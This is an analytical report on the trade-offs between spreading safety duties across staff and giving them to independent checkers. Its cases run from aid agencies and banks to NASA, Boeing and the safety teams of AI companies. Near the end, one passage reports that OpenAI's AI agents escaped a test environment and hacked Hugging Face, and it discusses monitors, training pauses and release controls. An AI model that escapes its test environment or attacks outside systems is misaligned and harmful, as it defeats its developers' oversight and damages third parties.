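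Governments and aid agencies adopted "gender mainstreaming" after a United Nations conference on women in Beijing in 1995. They were supposed to consider how every aid project, whether it built roads or schools, would affect women and men. *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd, 2011), a review for the African Development Bank, covered 26 evaluations of this work at agencies such as the World Bank, UNICEF and the British, Swedish and Norwegian aid agencies. It concluded that mainstreaming had not made gender everyone's business. Agencies had written policies, but senior managers had not followed them up with staff, money or consequences, a pattern that evaluators called "policy evaporation".

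Staff often put the targets they already had ahead of the shared duty. In Kenya, some district engineers found their training on gender and similar issues eye-opening, but under their contracts they were judged on the quality of their roads. At UNICEF, evaluators interviewed 94 people who had no special gender role, and only two of them had gender equality among their key assignments. Swiss aid staff said they kept being given new themes, including youth, corruption and climate change, without any of their existing work being removed.

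Little of the policy reached the World Bank's main work, lending. Of 307 loans and grants supporting policy reforms, 53 (17%) included at least one measure related to women or gender. Such measures made up less than 1% of all the measures in these operations.

An engineer who concentrates on roads under these conditions is acting sensibly. Training can teach the engineer to notice that a new road bypasses the market where women sell food, but moving the road takes time and money, and the engineer gets no credit for it under the contract. More training would not change those incentives. A hospital has the same problem if it teaches its managers about AI faults and then judges them only on waiting times.

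In principle, Britain's aid department had made all its staff responsible. Its evaluators found that nobody had to answer for results and warned that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility".

### What became of the specialists

Many agencies cut gender specialist posts, or had few to begin with, long before other staff had learned to handle gender as part of their ordinary work. Agencies would eventually need few specialists if everyone did this. In May 2009 the World Bank formally assigned 16 staff to gender and 267 to the environment. The Asian Development Bank had planned for four full-time gender specialists at its headquarters but had only two until 2008. The European Commission cut its main budget for gender mainstreaming just as its programme of action was due to begin.

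Britain's aid department assigned gender issues to its social development advisers, who were busier with poverty reduction, and never built up a group of gender specialists. It hired outside consultants to fill the gaps but lost their knowledge when they left.

Many agencies relied on "gender focal points", staff who promoted gender equality alongside other duties, much like security champions. At the UN Development Programme, they were often the most junior people in the office and had no job description for the role. Norway's aid agency set up a network of focal points in the late 1990s, but the network had fallen apart by 2004 because it lacked status, a mandate and management support. Software companies have lost networks of security champions for similar reasons. Central banks' climate work and some AI companies' safety teams have also shrunk when leaders' priorities changed.

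The failure of Sweden's focal points was more surprising because they knew the subject well. Their colleagues in the embassies decided that gender was the focal point's job and stopped thinking about it. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's action is enough, so it does no harm if everyone else holds back. One report about a triage tool, for example, may get it fixed for the whole hospital. But one person at an embassy cannot do the gender analysis for every road, school and water project. Naming a single person works for a duty that somebody has to carry out once, but a duty that comes up in every decision also needs the people who make those decisions to take part.

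### Forms without work behind them

Agencies produced many checklists, manuals and toolkits to help ordinary staff. Risby and Todd found that the checklists soon became "administrative rituals". Staff often filled them in to get a project approved and did not look at them again while it was running. At the World Food Programme, employees scattered stock phrases from the gender policy through their performance reports, which made it impossible to tell what anyone could do or had done.

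Few agencies monitored gender results during a project, so they had little success to show for the work, which discouraged staff from trying. This failure was hard to see from the approval forms alone, which gave the impression that gender was part of most projects.

A hospital can test whether its AI checklist has also become a formality. It could submit a few requests with deliberate faults, such as one for a triage tool that nobody has tested on older patients, and count how many the reviewers stop. If the forms are all complete and the reviewers approve every request, the checklist shows only that people can fill in the form.

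The gender evaluations are better evidence of how mainstreaming failed than of what would have worked instead. They mostly examined agencies' procedures, because the agencies had little data on results. They do not show that specialist units would have lasted. Before 1995 many agencies had pursued "women in development", an approach that relied more on separate projects for women, and it too had lost money and attention to newer priorities.

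Evaluation alone did not fix the problems. The World Bank's evaluators found much the same weaknesses in 1995, 2005 and 2010. The African Development Bank had never evaluated its gender work when Risby and Todd wrote their review. *Evaluation Synthesis of Gender Mainstreaming at the AfDB* (2020) later examined the bank's record under a 2014–2018 gender strategy to help it write the next strategy.

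### Counting farm payments as climate spending

Agencies also relabeled their gender work without changing much of it. Many projects kept counting the women who took part but now reported the numbers as progress on gender equality. The European Union did something similar with climate, and its auditors estimated the extent.

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, spread across its programmes. In 2021 the European Commission reported that the EU had met the target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this figure was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was around 13%.

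The spending was real, but the Commission overstated how much of it would help the climate. It counted 100%, 40% or none of each type of spending, according to how much it expected that type to help, and many of these weights were generous. More than 80% of the overstatement came from farming.

For example, the Commission counted €17.5 billion of direct payments to farmers as climate spending. Farmers can lose part of their EU payments if they break certain rules on the environment, food safety and animal welfare. The Commission used 20% of most direct payments to represent that penalty, then counted 40% of that portion, or 8% of the payments, as climate spending. The auditors found that actual penalties were far below 20%, that farmers who broke the rules often got only a warning, and that small farmers faced no penalty. They judged the contribution to the climate to be negligible.

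The Commission's climate spending total also included €16.1 billion to support farming in areas with poor natural conditions, such as mountains. These payments help keep land in use, which may prevent wildfires, but they also sustain farm production and its emissions. Half of the reported climate spending went to agriculture, and EU farm emissions had not fallen since 2010.

Even 13% may be too high. The auditors accepted €28 billion of "greening" payments because they followed the Commission's method, although studies suggested greening had changed practices on only 2% to 5% of farmland. The auditors call their own figures indicative, since nobody can measure exactly how much a farm payment helps the climate.

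A later audit found the same problem on a smaller scale. EU countries had to spend at least 37% of the EU's Covid-19 recovery fund on climate measures. By February 2024 they had earmarked €275 billion for them, or 42.5% of the money allocated. The European Court of Auditors warned in *Green transition* (2024) that the fund's climate contribution could be overestimated, and Kate Abnett of Reuters reported that the overestimate was at least €34.5 billion. Some countries had counted salaries and IT systems as green. Without the €34.5 billion, the climate share falls to about 37.2%, just above the target.

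Organisations are tempted to relabel existing work when they set a target for spending or staff time without first defining what counts. A hospital that promised to spend 10% of its IT budget on AI safety could meet the target by counting the password resets and software updates it already paid for. This can be worse than having no target, because people who believe the work is under way stop asking for it. The hospital could avoid this by counting only work it would not have done without the target and having someone outside the IT department check the list.

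### Where sharing the duty worked

Still, a shared duty does not always fade. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, points out that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome free-riding. A shared duty can also weaken a lot and still be useful. In the earlier example of a firm that makes 10,000 decisions involving AI, with harm spread evenly across them, trained staff caught 15% of the harm and specialists caught 4%. The staff's share would have to fall by almost three-quarters before the specialists caught more.

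Australia's former aid agency, AusAID, is the most encouraging case in Risby and Todd's review. It made senior and middle managers directly responsible for carrying out its gender policy and for the results. It introduced a reporting tool to record those results, and it published annual reports on its performance, so managers could expect questions about gender again the following year. It also went from one gender specialist to six, including one at director level.

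The Asian Development Bank instead had individual projects draw up their own gender plans at the design stage, and it hired local specialists in six countries, including Bangladesh, Nepal and Vietnam. The specialists knew local conditions and were close enough to help staff while there was still time to change a project. But the bank had not yet made sure that staff carried out the plans, and it paid the specialists out of temporary funds.

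Across many agencies, gender work also did better in health and education than elsewhere. Staff on a school project already count pupils, so they can easily count the girls and see whether more are attending, while staff on a road project have no such figure readily available. In hospitals, AI safety may spread most easily through work that staff already measure, such as reviews of patients who came to harm after a long wait.

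AusAID and the Asian Development Bank both asked ordinary staff to do more and gave them more specialists to turn to. AusAID also gave its managers a reason to care. Most of the agencies whose efforts faded had too few specialists to support the staff who were supposed to share the work.

Two agencies are thin evidence, and what we know of AusAID's success comes partly from its own reports. Risby and Todd warn against treating accountability and incentives as a proven cure. Of the 26 evaluations, 20 stressed the importance of incentives, but none found an agency with a complete system to study. The agents in the sepsis experiment improved when one of them could change any file, but few of the gender specialists in these evaluations had the power to change a project, let alone stop one.

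## Specialists with the power to say no

A specialist who can stop a project may still hesitate if doing so would mean losing a bonus or a promotion. Suppose an analyst in a hospital's digital team thinks there is a 30% chance that a new triage tool has a serious fault. Reporting it would delay the launch and lose the analyst a $5,000 bonus. If the analyst keeps quiet and the fault is real, there is a 10% chance that someone traces it back to them, which would cost them $50,000 in future pay. The expected cost of silence is therefore $1,500 (0.3 × 0.1 × $50,000), compared with $5,000 for speaking up. Even if more training made the analyst certain of the fault, the expected cost of silence would only rise to $5,000, the same as for speaking up.

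Many analysts would report the fault anyway because they care about patients. The hospital can make this easier by paying them the same whether or not the tool launches, and by having someone outside the digital team decide their promotions.

### Three jobs in a bank

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applied the same reasoning to models. A model here is a method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as how likely a borrower is to default. The guiding principle of their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Challengers need competence, which training can provide. They also need incentives to object, which are stronger if they work apart from the developers and their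 pay rewards good criticism. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the bank and the support of senior managers, and they need that too.

Suppose a bank wants a new model for approving mortgages. The lending department owns the model and is responsible for how it performs. The department has to make sure the model suits its purpose, tell the validators about any changes and give them the information they need.

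The validators neither build nor use the model, and they gain nothing from approving it. They examine its design and data, try extreme inputs and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should restrict or reject the model. After launch, the bank reviews the model at least once a year. It also tracks how often staff override the model, because frequent overrides suggest a problem with it.

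Internal auditors check that the validators did this work on time, that the bank's list of models is complete, and that the validators have the skills, standing and incentives to report bad news. The auditors do not repeat the work themselves, and they report to the board. Banks commonly call this division of labour the "three lines of defence", though the phrase does not appear in the guidance.

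The regulators had reasons not to rely on the people who use a model. Users may not question a model that barely affects their results, and they look hardest at the parts that affect their own pay. They also seldom object to errors in their favour. For example, a loan officer who earns more by lending more is unlikely to complain that a model approves too many loans.

A bank can have all three groups and still fail to control a risk. In January 2012 JPMorgan's investment office, which had exceeded a risk limit, wanted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of its trades. The bank's reviewers noticed that the calculations ran on error-prone spreadsheets but approved the model, expecting the office to automate them. The office never did, and nobody made sure that it did. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The office lost about $6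 billion that year. JPMorgan's own inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the reviewers.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge, and challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to bring about changes. But the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous it is "rather than on organizational structure". Banks with an urgent business need may also use a model before anyone has validated it, if they add other controls.

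According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A hospital that copied the banks' rules for its chatbot would therefore be using rules that no longer apply to chatbots in banks.

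The OCC's (2026) framework for its examiners partly fills this gap. It covers AI, which the OCC now calls "Super Intelligence", and suggests that banks may need more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. Newsroom America reports that the OCC published the framework in early November and did not intend it to create new expectations of banks.

### Do the checkers change decisions?

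The best evidence that independent checkers improve decisions comes from mortgages. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent. They could approve safer-looking loans themselves, but a risk manager on a fixed salary made the final decision on riskier ones. Berg compared loans on either side of that dividing line, and also loans from before and after May 2009, when the bank started sending more kinds of loan to risk managers. Defaults fell sharply among those kinds but not among the others. A risk manager's involvement cut the default rate by more than half.

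Risk managers still approved about 80% of the applications they saw, but their refusals may have excluded some good borrowers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 applications would lead to five defaults without any review. Risk managers refuse 20 of them, and the default rate among the other 80 is half as high, at 2.5%, so two of those loans default. The refusals prevent three defaults but also turn away 17 people who would have repaid. The bank may still benefit, since one default can cost more than several good loans earn. A hospital that refuses AI tools will also turn away some that would have helped patients, and it should take that into account.

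Creating a senior post seems to achieve less. After the financial crisis, US law required banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and with banks just below the size thresholds. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, as measured by swings in share price. They found weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

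By contrast, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that US banks with stronger and more independent risk functions before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. This may be because cautious banks chose to build stronger risk functions. Even if the risk functions did reduce risk, the two results are compatible, because a bank can appoint a chief risk officer to satisfy the law without giving that person real power. Berg's risk managers decided on actual loans, while a board committee may meet only once a quarter to discuss policy.

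Validators also miss a great deal, so even a bank that has them needs an outside supervisor who is willing to inspect its models. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which found more than 5,800 problems, about 30% of them serious, in the models that banks used to calculate how much capital they needed. The corrections increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend, by about €275 billion. Some of the problems came from unclear rules. But when supervisors separately reviewed how 55 banks managed their models, 14 of the 45 formal findings concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Some validators were not independent enough.

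Checkers also have less power over suppliers than over colleagues. In a survey by the financial industry association ProSight (2026), 89% of respondents said that their model-risk staff reported to an independent control group, and 40% said their institution would pause a model if a review found a severe enough problem. But 96% had not ended a relationship with a vendor over model-risk failings in the previous three years, and only 2% thought vendors were good at explaining the hidden parts of their models. Banks depend on these vendors because building their own models can cost too much. A hospital that buys its triage tool is in the same position, so it has more power before it signs the contract.

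### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers who saw the launch film could not tell how bad the damage was. They asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit but got none. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The engineers now had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, but they could not do that without the pictures. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

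Safety staff had taken part in meetings about the foam but had not pressed the engineers' concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that their silence weakened oversight, because people who do not speak up cannot provide "checks and balances". NASA's safety offices got much of their funding from the shuttle programme. Headquarters had a separate safety office, but it did not directly control the shuttle's safety staff. The programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements.

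The board wanted to take that last power away from them. It called for an independent technical authority with "complete control" over requirements and any waivers, according to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now. Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A separate safety organisation would have direct authority over safety staff at every level. The board warned that people inside NASA would resist its changes. It made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 before the next flight, Warwick reported in 2003.

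NASA opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests, and by early 2005 it had set up a technical authority under its chief engineer. It later gave much of this authority to senior engineers at its centres, who still reported outside the shuttle programme. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 urgent recommendations, according to BTW Media. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, so NASA paused flights again.

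The new arrangement faced a harder test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against the next launch because they wanted another section of foam redesigned first. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station. The two officials put their objections on record but did not try to block the flight, and the shuttle returned safely. They had no final veto, but Griffin had to hear their objections, answer them and take responsibility for the decision, which no one at his level had done for Columbia.

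The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

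The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some checks on its behalf. Around 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these engineers itself and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

Boeing carried out a survey in November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, and a congressional committee later published the results. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Employees who are afraid to report pressure may fear reporting faults too, though the survey does not show that any of them approved an unsafe part.

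In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. These officials were free to object but lacked the information that Boeing's employees had.

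A law passed in December 2020 tried to fix both problems. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. The employees can talk directly to FAA advisers, and manufacturers must give the FAA more information about critical systems. Boeing also changed how it managed these employees to separate them from the people running its aircraft programmes.

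The reforms helped but did not make the employees independent. In 2021 about a third of a small sample told the FAA that they still faced problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salary and furlough decisions. In 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that job only in September 2025.

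### Too far from the work

A checker can be too far removed from the work to know what to ask, as the FAA officials who approved the manual were. Separate teams can also be slow. Suppose a hospital's AI safety office can review four tools a month, but departments submit six. After a year, 24 tools are waiting and a new request takes six months to reach the front of the queue. By then the department may have signed a contract and trained its nurses, so a refusal would waste months of work. Some departments will start to describe new tools as updates to old ones, because updates need no review.

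Bank staff have found similar ways around the checks on them. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost 250,000 loan applications and showed that loan officers who earned more by lending more manipulated customers' credit ratings. A computer calculated the ratings from hard facts such as income, but the officers could still manipulate the results because they typed in those facts. A reviewer who sees only the finished rating cannot tell that it was manipulated.

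Even a good validation team can also miss AI that staff use every day, because nobody has classed it as that team's job. In ProSight's survey, 59% of respondents said their institutions recorded AI systems separately from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 42% said their institutions never validated the AI systems on the separate list. The most common control was human review of the AI's output, and only 10% tested how often it made things up.

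A specialist team can be effective even at a distance. The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. But they usually answered within a day or two, and each branch always dealt with the same person, who learned how far to trust its loan officers. A hospital could similarly assign one reviewer to each department, promise a decision on most tools within two weeks, and reserve longer reviews for the dangerous ones. The reviewer should join the discussion before the department chooses a vendor. Changing reviewers every few years would also be sensible, because someone who approved a tool may not want to admit that it was a mistake.

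### What older industries actually require

Delcourt's essay on the "factory-gate fallacy" treats banking, aviation and other mature industries as proof that safety skills belong wherever people use a dangerous technology. The rules in those industries do require such skills, but they also require someone separate to check the work.

| Field | Ordinary staff | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| US banks under the 2011 guidance | Owners make sure that staff develop and use models properly | Validators can restrict a model, and auditors check the validators |
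| US drug factories | Everyone who makes or handles a drug has training for the task | A quality control unit can reject any batch |
| US nuclear plants | People whose work affects quality have training in it | Quality assurance staff have the authority to report problems and propose solutions |
| US airlines | Mechanics have training for the repairs they do | A separate inspection unit checks critical repairs, and nobody inspects their own |
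| Carmakers that follow the standard ISO 26262 | Engineers have the safety skills their tasks require | For the most dangerous functions, the assessor comes from outside the department responsible |

The US nuclear rules require quality assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. The car standard requires more independence for riskier work. A colleague can check some low-risk work, but the riskiest work needs an assessor with different management and a different budget.

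So mature industries both spread competence and concentrated it. An airline mechanic is dangerous if they cannot recognise a cracked part, or if they sign off a critical repair without a second inspection. Delcourt partly accepts this, but would require a separate validator only in the largest organisations, even though a hospital that treats 2,000 emergency patients a week could do serious harm with one bad triage tool.

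These rules show what regulators have learned to demand, but they are weaker evidence of what works. Boeing had trained engineers and a unit that checked designs for the regulator, and the unit still failed. Older industries also have an advantage over AI. An airline inspector has a manual that describes a sound repair, while someone who validates a language model often has to invent the test.

A small clinic cannot afford both a validator and an auditor. The Federal Reserve and OCC addressed a similar problem for small banks in 2011 by expecting less of those that used few models. They also let banks hire outsiders to validate their models, but a bank that did this still needed someone on staff who could understand the results and make sure the bank fixed any problems. German law similarly requires health facilities with more than 20 employees to appoint a medical device safety officer,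 and forbids them from penalising the officer for doing the job.

A clinic could likewise pay an outside firm to test its triage tool and ask one senior nurse to work with the firm. The firm might soften its report to be hired again, so the clinic's owners, not the department that wants the tool, should choose and pay it. The nurse could tell the testers things they would not find in the data, such as how often colleagues enter a blood pressure reading an hour late.

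## Safety and ethics teams inside AI companies

AI companies employ their own testers, and several have moved these specialists from dedicated teams into product groups. The companies usually say the work will continue, closer to the engineers. Specialists who have left often say the work lost staff, computing power and influence.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. Product designers often could not tell how those rules applied to their work, so the ethics and society team showed them, and made new rules where none existed. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might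 cause harm.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When one employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said the team was "evolving", with more of the work going to individual product teams. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

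Microsoft said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. It reported nearly 350 in May 2023, 129 of them full-time, and more than 400 by the end of the year. The loss of seven posts is small compared with those totals, but the totals include people with other duties and don't show whether anyone still helped designers work out what a rule meant.

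Microsoft describes its arrangement as a hub and spoke. The hub includes the Office of Responsible AI, and the spokes are "Responsible AI Champs", whom business leaders appoint in engineering and sales teams. These champions tell colleagues about the rules, look out for problems and help teams assess them. The ethics and society team had worked between the hub and the champions, so removing it left the champions with fewer specialists to call on.

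Microsoft's team found a problem with Bing Image Creator before launch but could only recommend remedies. In 2022 it warned that the tool, which turns written prompts into pictures, could imitate living artists closely enough to threaten their income. It proposed blocking artists' names from prompts and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

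In December 2023 a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, tested the same product in his own time and found that it would produce violent and sexualised images. He reported this inside the company and, dissatisfied with the response, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in March 2024. Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts. The company said it had good internal channels for such reports. Nobody can know whether the old team would have caught the fault or been able to get it fixed. Jones could spot the fault and report it, but he could not make anyone act on it.

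### Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which it had formed in 2019. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. The team had already shrunk in an earlier restructuring. Business Insider reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying out its ideas. Breaking up a team with so little power may do less harm than it appears to.

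There is little record of what its members did afterwards, but a later change suggests where Meta's risk reviews in general were heading. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of how new features might affect privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex ones. Zvika Krieger, who had run another of Meta's responsibility teams, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. Similarly, the road engineers in Kenya who ignored their gender training were not mainly judged on gender issues under their contracts.

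### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had four years to find a way to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The promised 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had when it made the promise, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units four years later, the 20 promised units are only 2% of the new total. OpenAI seems not to have kept even this promise. People who knew the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came near the 20%.

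Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the members more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024).

Much of the expertise went to other companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. John Schulman, who took over alignment work at OpenAI, followed him there in August. Sutskever founded his own company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained at the company. He thought the others had left without coordinating, and described people "individually giving up". The senior departures hurt OpenAI more than the field, since most of these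 people continued safety research elsewhere.

The team's papers are a misleading guide to what survived, because research takes months to write up and papers that appear soon after a team dissolves mostly describe its earlier work. In June and July 2024, OpenAI published work on reading the internal computations of GPT-4 and on making a model's answers easier to check. Leike was an author of both papers, although he had already left. OpenAI's later hiring is better evidence that it still wanted alignment research. Its recruits included Tomek Korbak, who had worked on training methods at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, though OpenAI later dismissed both.

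### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other groups, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned about a month later. Brundage later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier developers.

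In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI said the seven were doing similar work but did not specify where, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Achiam resigned in July.

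Gizmodo treated OpenAI's Mission Alignment team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which overstates what OpenAI lost in 2026. Mission Alignment had seven people and mostly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, while a separate alignment team was still doing technical research. A count of dissolved teams with "alignment" or "safety" in their names gives Mission Alignment the same weight as Superalignment, which had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power.

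### The 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI's Preparedness team has more bearing on catastrophic risk than either of those, because it tested models for dangerous capabilities. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI reassigned him the following year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to run it in February 2026 and held the post for about five months.

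In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened, according to a commentary on the change, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Glaese reports to Chen, so the person in charge of safety answers to the executive in charge of training new models. The bank regulators' 2011 guidance tried to keep the people who check models from answering to those who develop them.

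That same month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and split its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that different people are now responsible for different risks, but disagree on whether those people still form a team.

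TNW gives the best case for the change. Warnings can pile up unread with a central team, and analysts who work beside the engineers learn sooner what a model can do. But risks overlap. A model that is good at hacking is also better able to escape its developer's controls, and whoever is responsible for cybersecurity might leave that problem to whoever is responsible for self-improvement.

In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on its scale, in its new model, Astra. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Under a new rule for training and testing, automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and staff must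 stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

A company that had stopped caring about safety would be unlikely to take such costly steps. But the pause followed an embarrassing public failure, and OpenAI has not said whose advice led to it. In September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirms that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

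### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 contains the rules for releases, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers to them. Test results go to a Safety Advisory Group, which judges how much risk would remain after safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, since it has no ability to "filibuster". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that a new version of the framework was on the way in August.

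Real power to refuse lies with the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can reverse a decision. When OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several of the managers whose work it would review. Altman left that September (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general over OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can halt a release that the company's own rules would allow. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) thinks the most important concession was the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. But the committee depends on staff to tell it about problems, and those staff work for the people it oversees.

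Anthropic's specialists test its models for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to go ahead with a model. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was also the company's chief science officer, so he was no more independent of model development than Glaese is.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, relies heavily on written risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if the company wants to proceed partly because rivals' models are already about as dangerous as its own, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members are outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic and have the power to elect directors. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review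 of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers (Anthropic). These reviews give the trust a source of information other than the company's managers, which OpenAI's framework does not guarantee its committee.

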